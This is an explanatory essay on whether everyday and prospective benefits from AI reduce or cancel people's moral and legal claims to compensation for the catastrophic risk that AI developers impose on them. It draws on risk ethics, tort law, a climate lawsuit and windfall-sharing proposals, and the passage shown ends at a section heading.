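# Whether benefits people already receive from AI offset their claims for imposed AI risk

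## What is claimed, and what might count against it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe that kills or ruins people across a whole society, or all of humanity. Nearly everyone alive bears that risk, and few of them had any say in whether companies should build the technology. Many of the same people already benefit from AI through free or cheap chatbots, and they may also benefit from medicines and economic growth that AI helps produce. Some philosophers and policy writers argue that those who impose the risk owe everyone else, usually in the form of compensation or a share of the profits. Whether the benefits people already receive reduce that debt is a separate and difficult question.

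Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive ability, she shares the danger whether she agrees or not. They argue that fairness therefore requires her to get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom others expose to risk, especially where nobody could fully compensate them after the harm, for instance because they would be dead. A *risk claim* is what an exposed person may demand on these grounds. To *offset* the claim means to count a benefit against it, so that developers owe that person less, or nothing.

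The girl is an easy case in one respect, since she has apparently received no benefits from AI. People who have benefited are harder cases, and a footnote in the same paper is relevant to them. In it, Bostrom and his co-authors warn that charging an activity for the harm it does to outsiders, without also crediting it for the good it does them, could produce worse incentives than doing neither. Their point is about innovation policy, but an argument for offsetting can start from it.

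### Four people

Suppose that four people face exactly the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

The *user* talks to a chatbot every day, at work and at home. It drafts her letters, and last month it explained a blood test to her before she could get an appointment. She pays a small subscription for the chatbot and would be sorry to lose it.

The *farmer* has no internet access and has never used AI. Any benefit he has had from it came through other people, perhaps as a cheaper seed variety or a better vaccine at the district clinic.

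The *abstainer* owns a phone and a laptop and could use everything the user does. She declines, partly because she thinks the companies are acting recklessly and does not want to be their customer.

The *translator* used to live on commercial work that clients now give to machines, and his income has fallen. He does use AI, since his remaining work is mostly correcting its output, and he enjoys some of the same conveniences as the user.

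The abstainer and the farmer get about equally little direct benefit from AI, but only the abstainer had a choice. The user and the translator may run the same programs for the same number of hours, yet one may be better off than five years ago and the other worse off. If benefits don't affect a risk claim, all four people have the same claim. Otherwise, one has to decide what counts as a benefit, to whom, and compared with what.

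### How large the risk is

Expert estimates of the risk differ enormously and measure different things. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly. It rose to 10% if progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

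Surveys about extinction concern a different outcome. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Estimates from prominent individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25%, and puts the lowest estimates at effectively zero.

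Experts give higher probabilities and nearer dates when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% if nobody adds new safeguards. The study counted either a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and the researchers describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The panel also judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks, and general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies the most responsible for addressing them.

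Averaging such numbers would be a mistake. They suggest that if people have a risk claim, it concerns a risk that is not negligible, but they leave the size of the claim very uncertain. If the claim grows in proportion to the probability, the experts' answer for rapid progress supports a claim five times as large as their answer for slow progress.

### Three questions about one risk

People who argue about AI risk often fail to separate three questions. The question of *permission* is whether developers may impose the risk at all. The question of *exposure* is whether they owe people anything for putting them in danger, even if nothing goes wrong. The question of *harm* is what they owe if the harm occurs.

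In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) argues that AI companies are gambling with the lives of eight billion people without asking them, and that this is morally impermissible. He compares the gamble to a taxi driver's proposal to jump a bridge that has begun to open, which would save five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction because AI might also save humanity from other dangers. Aaronson's argument uses AI's benefits to justify taking the risk, but a benefit to humanity can justify a risk without compensating the particular people who bear it.

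Flights over houses raise all three questions in a milder form, and British law answers each differently. Under the *Civil Aviation Act 1982*, a householder cannot sue for trespass or nuisance merely because aircraft pass over the house at a reasonable height and within the air navigation rules. The airline may therefore fly over the house without paying the householder for exposure to the risk. But if the aircraft causes material loss or damage on the ground, the victim can recover the loss from the airline without proving negligence, even though the flight was lawful.

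On one view in moral theory, people have a right that others not put them at risk, but others may infringe it if they compensate for every infringement. Holm (2016) examines this view in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* and thinks it runs into serious practical problems, since nearly everything anyone does puts somebody at some risk. On this view, compensation helps make a risk acceptable, rather than repairing a wrong already done. Hayenhjelm compares these two roles in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*.

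If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so asking what is owed for the harm would have no practical use. Claims concerning the worst outcomes therefore have to rest mainly on people's exposure to the risk, and any payment would have to come before the catastrophe.

### Better off than what, and judged when

Suppose the householder under the flight path also takes two cheap flights a year. She is probably better off than she would be in a world without aircraft, but worse off than in a world where the same aircraft take a route over the sea, because there she would have both her holidays and a safe roof. The situation chosen for the comparison is the *baseline*, and the choice can determine whether she counts as better off before anyone has measured a benefit. Robert Nozick's standard definition of full compensation includes a baseline, since a payment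 fully compensates someone for another person's act if it leaves them no worse off than they would have been had that person not acted. With AI, one has to say what "not acted" means. It could mean a world with no AI at all, or a world that has today's chatbots and nobody racing to build something more dangerous.

The time at which a risk is judged matters as much. It can be judged *ex ante*, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by how they fare once the outcome has occurred. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) uses a case from the philosopher Rahul Kumar to show how much the two judgments can differ. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. One of them, an Amish man named Jeb, loses an arm.

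Endörfer supposes that $500,000 would fully make up for such an injury. An ex post scheme pays that sum only to those whom debris hits. An ex ante scheme pays everyone under the flight paths the same sum multiplied by the chance of injury, which is 50 cents, and pays nothing more afterwards. Both schemes have an expected cost of $5 million, for either ten injuries at $500,000 or ten million payments of 50 cents. Yet it seems callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents. If Jeb also benefits from aviation, through cheaper goods that arrive by air, even a small saving outweighs his ex ante claim of 50 cents. Ex post, the same saving is small beside the loss of his arm. Whether a benefit looks big enough to offset a risk claim therefore depends heavily on whether one weighs it before or after the harm.

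AI risk does not fit this pattern well. It is almost certain in advance that debris will injure some people, though nobody knows whom. A global AI catastrophe is unlikely on most of the estimates above, but it would harm a large part of humanity at once. Endörfer allows that even those who favour the ex post view might discount a harm by its probability when it is not nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. The risk to an average person is also far larger than Jeb's. A 2% chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity gives an average person at least a 0.2% chance of death, or 2,000 in a million.

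### The kinds of benefit

The user's chatbot is the plainest kind of benefit, a service she uses directly, and its value can be considerable. In a summer 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts predicted how much money American adults who use chatbots would want, on average, to give them up for a month. The median prediction was about $450. Some respondents pointed out that a minority of very heavy users raises the average, so the typical user may well want much less.

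Medical advances can help people who never use AI. The experts in that survey expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. That difference might matter more to the farmer than any chatbot could. But many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much in the near term where poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high. Economic growth can also benefit non-users through wages, prices and public services, though perhaps unevenly. The median expert expected rapid AI progress to raise growth in advanced economies to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% over the past two decades, with a much smaller change in developing economies.

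Only the chatbot figure values a *received* benefit, meaning one that a person has already had, directly or through others' use. The forecasts for 2050 describe *prospective* benefits, which may not arrive and which some of the people now exposed to the risk will not live to see. The largest of these benefits also depend on rapid progress, and the institute's experts raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 10% if progress is rapid. Anyone who sets a prospective benefit against a risk claim is therefore counting something that the catastrophe could prevent.

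### Three possible answers, and the windfall

There are three things one can say about received benefits and risk claims:

- They *cancel* the claim: people who share in the gains from AI have already had what fairness requires, and developers owe them nothing more for the risk.
- They *reduce* it: the gains are part payment, and developers owe whatever remains.
- They *leave it untouched*: a gain from AI, however welcome, is not payment for having been put in danger.

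The choice affects how much money people might receive. If advanced AI produces an *AI windfall*, meaning exceptionally large profits, some of it might go to the people who bore the risk. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, proposed a Windfall Clause under which firms would commit in advance to give away part of such profits. The money would go to a "distributor", a body that puts it to beneficial use or hands it on. Suppose the distributor values each person's risk claim at $1,000 a year, and the user has received $600 of value from AI beyond what she paid. If benefits leave claims untouched, she and the farmer each receive $1,000. If benefits reduce claims, she receives $400, and the farmer receives $1,000 minus the value of whatever AI has done for him through others. If benefits cancel claims, she receives nothing, and the farmer's payment depends on whether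 an indirect gain is enough to count as sharing.

This choice affects only the part of a windfall that people claim because of risk. Bostrom and his co-authors give other reasons for sharing, which are that it would work as insurance while nobody knows who will end up rich, and that it would become very cheap. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. Somebody who thinks the user has no risk claim left could still want her to have that income. But a distributor that subtracts the user's $600 from a payment for risk will also need a rule for the translator's lost income, and another for the services that the abstainer could have had but turned down.

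## The view that shared benefit makes the risk fair

The argument that benefits cancel a risk claim starts from a difficulty with such claims, which philosophers call the *problem of paralysis*. If everyone had an absolute right not to be put in any danger by others, nobody could drive through a town, since each driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian dies, or heat a house with coal, since the smoke threatens the neighbours' health. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) approaches the problem through Nozick's question of how small a probability of violating someone's rights is enough to violate them.

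One possible solution is that the right lapses below some probability. Nozick objected that people who believe in such rights think that stealing even a penny violates them. They recognise no minimum size of harm, so they have no obvious reason to recognise a minimum probability. A cutoff would do little to help AI developers anyway. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. On the experts' lower estimate, an average person's risk is at least one in 500, which is far above all of these.

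Consent is no easier to use, because if actual consent is necessary, every resident can veto every driver. Some philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to before they knew their own place in society, but the answer depends on how those people would handle uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts two versions. John Rawls thought that people who knew nothing about their odds would choose the society whose worst-off members fare best. John Harsanyi assumed that they had an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the society with the highest expected welfare. People reasoning as Harsanyi proposed might accept a gamble on AI that people reasoning as Rawls proposed would refuse.

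Requiring compensation for every infringement is little better, since every driver would then owe something to every pedestrian. Holm concludes in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* that the problem seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can say where the threshold lies. So anyone who makes a claim against AI developers for imposing risk has to explain why they have no similar claim against each careful driver who passes. A natural explanation is that they benefit from the roads too, and this seems to apply to AI as well.

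### Adding up benefits, or weighing them person by person

Hansson's *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004) distinguishes two ways of weighing benefits against risks. Under *collectivist* weighing, standard in risk analysis, an activity is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh its total risks. Under *individualist* weighing, standard in the ethics of clinical trials, it is acceptable only if each person's own benefits outweigh that person's own risk. A drug trial that endangered one patient for the sake of a thousand others could be acceptable under the collectivist standard but not the individualist one.

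Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The country as a whole gains more from the factory than it loses in health, but the neighbours bear the whole health risk and get a much smaller share of the money. Collectivist weighing, which compares total benefits with total risks, doesn't account for their complaint. It can also require sacrificing someone, as in Hansson's case of a gas leak at a chemical works. If the manager sends in the only competent repairman, the repairman has a 90% chance of dying. If the manager vents the gas outside, the repairman is safe but each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in therefore results in fewer expected deaths, 0.9 rather than 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman.

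Totals are also less reliable for catastrophes than for everyday accidents. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because chance evens out over many crashes. Hansson points out that chance does not even out in this way for a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life. The same is true of an AI catastrophe, because a society that suffers one has no later chances to make up the loss.

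Aaronson's argument for tolerating some risk of extinction is collectivist, so it gives the farmer no reason to think that anyone has treated him fairly. Individualist weighing would give him that reason, but it has a serious drawback. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, the collectivist principle taken to extremes neglects individual rights, while the individualist one lets minorities block social progress.

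### Hansson's criterion

Hansson proposed a way between the two in 2003 and developed it in a book in 2013. He assumes that everyone has a *prima facie* right that others not expose them to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. To find out what can override it, he works through five rules, and each corrects a fault in the one before:

1. *Someone gets a greater benefit.* This is the collectivist rule, and it would let the Swedish factory endanger its neighbours in order to enrich strangers.
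2. *The person at risk gets a greater benefit.* A resident of Stockholm gains nothing when a stranger drives past and puts her in danger, so this rule would let her stop all the traffic.
3. *Either she gets a greater benefit from the risk itself, or the risk belongs to a system in which several people bear the same risk and she gains more than she loses.* Motorists can now make an exchange, since each accepts the others' driving in return for being free to drive. But they can exchange only risks of the same kind.
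4. *The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.* One factory endangers her and makes something she never buys, while a distant factory endangers other people and makes something she uses. This rule lets people trade different risks and benefits through long chains.
5. *The system is also equitable.* Hansson imagines a society where one class lives safely and another does the dangerous work, and where the workers are only marginally better off than they would be outside society altogether. The system works to their advantage, but it doesn't give them a fair share of what it produces.

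Under Hansson's criterion, others may therefore expose someone to a risk only if the exposure belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This permits ordinary traffic without treating pedestrians only as parts of a total. It also requires anyone defending a risk to justify exposing a particular individual, whom Hansson calls Ms Smith in his example, whereas collectivist weighing requires them to show only that the risk is worth taking.

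Hansson's paper does not mention AI, so applying the criterion to AI involves some reconstruction. In its strongest form, the argument starts from the fact that people in a technological society constantly exchange risks and benefits with strangers, and nobody settles each exchange separately. The user accepts some danger from AI and gets her letters and medical explanations. The farmer accepts the same danger, but he may get a vaccine that AI helped to develop. On this argument, people can demand a fair share of the system's advantages, and that share is everything the right against risk entitles them to. A further payment for the risk would compensate them twice, so AI companies don't owe one, just as motorists don't owe payment to the pedestrians they pass.

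The step about paying twice is needed because without it the criterion shows only that developers may impose the risk. Hansson is more cautious. He says in a note that the right should be overridden but not cancelled altogether, and he cites earlier work on the duties that remain. *Rights, risks, and residual obligations* (Hansson and Peterson, 2001) lists the main ones as duties to compensate, communicate, improve, seek knowledge and have an appropriate attitude. Someone who holds that benefits cancel the claim could answer that a fair share of the benefits already is the compensation, but developers would still have the other four duties, including the duty to make the technology safer.

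### Does AI meet the conditions?

The first condition is that the risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking, and much depends on how broadly one defines that system. If it includes all of modern technology, almost everybody gains from it, but the gains from AI hardly matter to the argument. People who don't use AI have electricity and vaccines just as users do, so both groups would lose their claims even if neither had gained anything from AI. Benefits received from AI can cancel a claim only if the system is something more like AI development itself, though its exact boundaries are a separate problem.

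Within that narrower system, the condition of advantage has to hold for each person. The user probably gains something, which may or may not outweigh her share of the risk. The translator has lost income, so AI may fail the condition for him even before the risk is counted. The farmer's case is uncertain because nobody has shown him how AI has benefited him. Under Hansson's standard of proof, this uncertainty counts against the developers, because they have to justify exposing him to the risk.

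The condition can also be too easy to meet. Hansson's workers count as advantaged even though they are only marginally better off than they would be outside society, which is a low baseline. Similarly, if the baseline is a world without AI, a modest benefit from AI might be enough for someone who thinks the risk is tiny. Hansson's requirement of equity partly prevents this, because the size of people's share matters as well as whether they come out ahead.

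Suppose that bearing the risk is as bad for each person as losing $400 a year. A user gets $1,000 a year of value from AI beyond what she pays, and an early shareholder in an AI company gets $1 million. The system works to the advantage of both, but the shareholder gets a thousand times as much while bearing the same risk. On Hansson's theory, a person can therefore gain from AI and still have a claim against the risk, because the system that benefits her is inequitable.

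The shareholder might reasonably reply that an equitable share need not be an equal one, since investors put in money they could have lost and engineers put in years of work. Hansson's paper does not settle the matter, and he calls the criterion a preliminary proposal that needs specifying in several respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds only that an equitable system may have to remove, or compensate for, social inequalities that disease and disability cause. In Hansson's society the workers face far more danger than everyone else, whereas an AI catastrophe that threatened all of humanity would put the farmer and the shareholder in roughly equal danger. If shares should partly reflect the risks people bear, this would be some reason to divide equally at least the part of the benefits allotted for risk.

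This makes the criterion hard to use as an argument against sharing a windfall. If benefits are currently distributed inequitably, one remedy is to pay some of the profits to people who have received little. Payments to the farmer could then help make the system fair enough to justify the risk. A promise to pay later might not be enough, since the criterion applies to the exposure he faces now.

### Sharing benefits and sharing risks

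Motorists share the benefits of driving, but perhaps they owe each other nothing for ordinary driving because they also endanger one another. George Fletcher built an account of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, on this idea in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He argues that people have a right to recover for injuries caused by a *nonreciprocal* risk, meaning one that is greater in degree and different in order from the risks they impose in return. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so after a collision neither side can recover unless the other was negligent. A householder under the flight path poses no danger to the aircraft, so on Fletcher's account she can recover without proving negligence.

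Fletcher uses the idea to explain some older cases. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case, a landowner's new reservoir burst through an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir was lawful, but the courts still made its owner pay. Fletcher thinks they would have decided differently in textile country, where neighbours would have exposed one another to similar dangers with their mills and reservoirs. He sees a principle of equal security behind these cases, which gives each person a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Compensation substitutes for the security that the victim lost, and the activity may still go on if society needs it.

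Ordinary people expose AI developers to everyday risks such as road accidents and infections, but very few could do anything that might destroy the developers' society. A user who got a model to help make a biological weapon might come close, though that danger would come partly from the developer's own product. Developers would also die in a global catastrophe, but that doesn't make the risk reciprocal, just as a pilot's death in a crash wouldn't cancel the householder's claim. Fletcher's test considers the danger that the victim poses to the person who created the risk. By that test, most of the public resembles the people on the ground, while rival AI companies resemble two aircraft in the same airspace.

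A developer might plead that it has no real choice, because rivals would build the same systems if it stopped. Fletcher accepts compulsion as an excuse, and discusses a cab driver who jumped from his moving cab, endangering pedestrians, because a gunman was threatening him. But he observes that people who blast rock or spray crops usually do so voluntarily and know the risks, and building AI seems closer to blasting than to fleeing a gunman. On his view, an excuse also would not remove the victim's right. He suggests that victims who cannot recover damages because of an excuse might have a claim to priority in a social insurance scheme. Someone designing a windfall payment could use that suggestion.

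Fletcher and Hansson therefore explain the absence of claims between motorists differently. A woman who never drives but buys groceries that arrive by lorry shares the benefits of road traffic and creates almost none of its danger. On Hansson's criterion, she may have no complaint about ordinary traffic, provided the system is equitable. On Fletcher's, a lorry that hits her has injured her through a nonreciprocal risk, and her benefit from lorries does not affect her claim. A chatbot user is in much the same position, though on a far larger scale. If Fletcher is right, the analogy with traffic does not show that the user's benefits cancel any of her claims.

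Fletcher's account is limited as a defence of risk claims because it gives a right to compensation only to people whom the risk has injured. A householder whom no aircraft ever hits gets nothing for having lived under the flight path. After the worst AI outcomes, no one would be able to use that right. The principle of equal security arguably also supports a claim for exposure alone, but that goes beyond what Fletcher says about compensation.

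Other writers doubt that reciprocity matters as much as Fletcher thinks. Adam Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason for it and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the risky activity are distributed. The distribution of benefits supports counting AI's benefits as an offset, since it is harder to treat the developer as the only one who gains when many people benefit. Avoidability counts strongly against the offset, because a company can decline to build a dangerous system, while the farmer can do nothing to avoid the risk.

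A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that John Oberdiek, in his book on imposing risk, may condemn risk impositions too often where risks are reciprocal and benefits widely shared. AI's benefits might be widely shared one day, and perhaps already are in some countries, but its risks are not reciprocal.

### A judge asks whether everyone has benefited

In 2017 Oakland and San Francisco sued five large oil companies, including BP and Chevron, over rising seas. The cities argued that the companies had created a public nuisance by selling fossil fuels while knowing the effects, and should help pay for sea walls and other protection. Judge William Alsup accepted the climate science but dismissed the suits. The *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaints* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2018) contains an unusually direct version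 of the argument from shared benefit.

Alsup described the law of nuisance as weighing the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. He counted the industrial revolution and the modern world, which had run on coal and oil, as benefits of that conduct. "All of us have benefitted," he wrote. He then asked whether it would be fair for people to ignore their own responsibility for using these fuels and blame the companies that had "supplied what we demanded".

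Alsup wrote that his order "recognizes but does not resolve these questions", and he decided the case on other grounds. Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency authority over emissions within the United States, which displaced the federal nuisance claims. He thought judges should defer to the legislature and the executive on emissions abroad. So the order is not legal authority for the view that benefits cancel a claim.

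According to the Climate Litigation Database's *City of Oakland v. BP p.l.c*, the cities appealed the dismissal in August 2018, and the case went back to the district court after an appeal ruling in May 2020. In January 2021 the cities asked to drop their federal claims and rely on California law alone. In October 2022 the district court rejected the companies' remaining arguments for staying in federal court and sent the suits back to state court. It also vacated an earlier ruling that it lacked jurisdiction over four of the companies, saying that both sides deserved a clean slate.

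As a moral argument, Alsup's passage combines two ideas. One is that people who have gained from an activity have less to complain about. The other is that they helped cause the problem by demanding the product, which resembles the fair-play principle that those who accept the benefits of a scheme should carry some of its burdens. Both ideas apply to the user. The farmer may have gained, but he never demanded anything from an AI company, and the abstainer deliberately refused to, so for them the argument has to rest on benefit alone.

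The benefits differ as well. Alsup was looking back on more than a century of progress that the cities' residents had already inherited. The benefits people have received from AI are real but recent, and any that might compare with those of the industrial revolution are still in the future. Anyone who says that everyone has benefited from AI on a similar scale is counting benefits that people have not yet received.

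Even in the climate case, saying that everyone has benefited doesn't establish how much each benefited. In his order, Alsup treats balancing the worldwide harms of fossil fuels against their worldwide benefits and allocating those harms and benefits among nations as separate, necessary tasks, and he assigns both to diplomats, agencies and elected officials. The balancing is collectivist weighing, and the allocation is close to what Hansson means by equity. A technology could produce more benefit than harm overall but distribute the two inequitably.

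Alsup also objected to the timing. Oakland and San Francisco had not yet built the sea walls, and he compared paying into a fund in advance to "walking to the pay window before the race is over". He said the companies would still be in business when the bills came. No AI company can promise to still be in business after a catastrophe that destroys the society it operates in.

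## Subtracting the value of benefits from what is owed

Even if shared benefits don't cancel a claim for imposed risk, they might still reduce it, and courts usually calculate damages this way. Compensation normally aims to put the victim of a wrong where they would have been without it, which American lawyers call the *rightful position*. Marks, in *Symmetrical Use of Universal Damages Principles*, gives the example of a wrongly dismissed employee. The firm owes the lost salary, but the employee no longer pays to travel to work and may have taken another job that they could not have done alongside the old one. If the firm had to pay the whole salary anyway, the employee would end up better off than if they had never been dismissed.

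The same reasoning applies to a risk claim. A comparison with the baseline includes gains as well as losses, so paying the user the full $1,000 without subtracting her $600 of benefits would overpay her by $600.

Courts can calculate this deduction exactly. *Making Whole, Making Better, and Accommodating Resilience* (Encarnacion, 2024) discusses a case in which a collision damaged a dock that had 25 years of use left, and the repairs left it with 35. The appeals court told the trial judge to deduct 10/35, or about 29%, from the cost of the repairs, because the owner would otherwise have got ten extra years of use for nothing.

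Encarnacion thinks judges move too quickly from the aim of making victims whole to subtracting whatever they have gained. He prefers the result in *Burr v. Clark*, where a technician who came to repair an old water boiler accidentally destroyed it. The boiler had originally cost $50. No used replacement was available, so the owners installed a new one, and the technician's employers had to pay the full $315.32. The owners ended up with a better boiler, but someone had to pay for the improvement, and Encarnacion thinks it fairer to charge the side that did the damage. His argument concerns damaged property, where the gain comes from the repair itself, so it does not apply neatly to a chatbot. Still, it suggests that the aim of making people whole leaves open who should keep a gain that comes with a loss.

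### The net loss to society

Porat and Posner (2014), in *Offsetting Benefits*, defend subtraction mainly because of how it affects the people who have to pay. Suppose an act does someone 100 of harm, gives her a separate benefit of 80, and affects nobody else. The social cost is only 20, and they think the wrongdoer should generally pay 20. If the law ignored benefits, someone whose act did 100 of harm and 120 of good would have to pay 100, and people would avoid some acts that do more good than harm. Bostrom and his co-authors had a similar worry about innovators.

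The calculation becomes more awkward when the benefit goes to someone other than the person harmed. Porat and Posner imagine a driver who rushes a passenger with a heart attack to hospital and hits a pedestrian on the way. The pedestrian loses 100 and the passenger gains 80. If the driver pays the pedestrian 20, his cost matches the net loss to society, but she is still 80 short. He could instead pay her 100 and recover 80 from the passenger, which would compensate her fully and still cost him only 20.

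If AI's benefits have gone to other people, the farmer is in the same position as the pedestrian. A developer that subtracted the user's benefits from the farmer's payment would be weighing risks and benefits collectively, in Hansson's sense, and the farmer would go uncompensated for the amount subtracted. To treat each claimant fairly, a developer can therefore subtract only the benefits that claimant has received.

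Even when the harm and the benefit fall on the same person, Porat and Posner would subtract the benefit only under two conditions. One is that the benefit must be a gain to society, not just a transfer from one person to another. They discuss a case in which someone negligently causes a fire that destroys a synagogue, and donors give $20 million to rebuild it. If he could deduct the donations from what he owes, the donors would in effect have paid his debt.

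This condition matters a good deal for AI because some of users' gains are other people's losses. Suppose a client used to pay a translator $500 for a job and now pays a machine's owner $20, which is also what the machine costs to run. The client saves $480. The translator loses $500 but earns $200 in the hours this frees, so he is $300 worse off. Society gains $180 overall. If the developer owes the translator nothing but subtracts the client's full $480 from her risk claim, it gets credit for $300 that the translator lost.

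The other condition is that the wrong made the benefit more likely. Porat and Posner summarise it as requiring that the benefit would not have existed without the wrongdoing, but the full version is stricter. Suppose a careless driver injures a woman on her way to the airport, and she misses a flight that crashes. The accident saved her life, but road accidents are just as likely to put people on doomed planes as to keep them off. A driver whose victim took a later flight that crashed would not have to pay for her death, so the driver whose victim was saved should get no credit either. Marks's general principle is that the limits on the harms wrongdoers pay for also limit the benefits they can claim credit for. An AI developer would have to show that its dangerous work made the benefit more likely, which is harder if the same tools could have come from safer work.

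### Why courts often refuse

Porat and Posner conclude that courts are right to be reluctant to subtract benefits from damages, although they think judges should do it in many cases where they currently don't. One reason for reluctance is that subtracting benefits can change how victims behave. If remarriage reduces a widow's damages for her husband's death, she has a reason to put off the wedding until after the trial. If using a chatbot reduced people's share of an AI windfall, some would give up a useful tool or hide how much they used it. For widows, Porat and Posner suggest a fixed deduction that applies whether or not they remarry. A fixed deduction from everybody's windfall payment would remove the reason to avoid AI, but it would also charge the farmer for benefits he has never had.

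Benefits that nobody asked for are also hard to value. If repairs raise the value of a damaged house from $10 million to $11 million, an owner who never intends to sell may have gained nothing she cares about, and deducting the extra $1 million from what she is owed could force her to borrow. Porat and Posner propose giving the wrongdoer a lien, a right to collect the extra value if she sells. Nothing similar would work for the explanation the user got of her blood test, because she can't sell it.

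Their remaining worry is about gains that come with uncompensated losses. They describe a forest ranger who can no longer do his job after an injury and now earns more in an office, but misses the outdoors. Crediting the wrongdoer with his higher pay while ignoring what he misses would overstate how well he has fared. The translator may have a similar complaint. AI speeds up his remaining work, but that work is mostly correcting machine translations, and he may have liked translating.

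### Section 920 and the harmed interest

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives American courts a rule for such cases. Restatements are summaries of the common law, written mainly for courts by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. They are not legislation, but judges often follow them. Under Section 920, published in 1979, if a wrongful act has harmed someone and also given a "special benefit to the interest of the plaintiff that was harmed", the court counts the value of that benefit against the damages, as far as this is equitable.

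In one of the illustrations, a surgeon operates on a patient's eye without consent and blinds it. If the operation saved the sight of the other eye, the surgeon can use this to reduce the damages, because the harm and the benefit both concern the patient's sight. In another, one man knocks down another, who therefore misses a ship that sinks with everyone on board. The victim's damages are not reduced, because the injury saved his life only by coincidence, as in the case of the airline passenger. An unlawfully imprisoned man who sells his story to the newspapers for a large sum can likewise still recover in full for his pain and humiliation, because the money serves a different interest.

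Porat and Posner would abandon the same-interest rule. They say that courts have never made clear what an "interest" is, and they see no reason why it should matter to deterrence or compensation. The cases support their complaint about vagueness. In 2013 a federal judge in Florida heard a claim from a patient who said that a drug she took to prevent bone fractures had damaged her jaw and teeth, and the judge refused to exclude evidence of how it had helped her. Bexis, a blogger who defends drug companies in court, cites this ruling and a similar one from the same year to argue that health is a single interest, so that a remission from cancer could count against a claim for hair loss. But the rulings decided only that the jury could hear the evidence.

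Other judges have read the rule more strictly. In *Ryan Bennett Lodato, et al. v. Kenneth Kappy, M.D.*, a case about the birth of a child after alleged medical negligence, a New Jersey appeals court would not let the doctor offset the parents' emotional harm with the joy of raising the child. Yet according to Porat and Posner, most courts that have considered the question subtract the emotional benefits of an unplanned child from the cost of raising the child, even though joy and money seem to be different interests.

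Medicine is the clearest candidate for an offset because its benefits and the risk of an AI catastrophe can both be expressed as chances of death, which makes them easier to compare. If an average person's risk of dying from AI is 2,000 in a million, and an AI system that detects cancer earlier on scans lowers one woman's risk of dying of cancer by 500 in a million, the system offsets a quarter of the danger to her life. Help with drafting letters is convenient and may save her money, but it doesn't protect her life.

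A catastrophe could also ruin people without killing them, so a risk claim may cover more than one interest. Suppose $900 of the user's $1,000 claim is for the danger to her life and $100 is for the danger to her livelihood. Of the $600 she has gained, $100 comes from medical help and $500 from help with drafting at work. Simple subtraction leaves her with $400. Under the same-interest rule, the medical help reduces the $900 to $800, and the drafting help can cancel at most the $100 for her livelihood, so she receives $800.

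Suppose that the translator moves to another town to look for work, and his new doctor happens to find a tumour early. This benefit is a coincidence, as in the missed-ship case. He would not have met that doctor without AI, but AI does not generally lead people to better doctors. An early diagnosis by a hospital AI system designed to find tumours would not be a coincidence.

### The new Restatement

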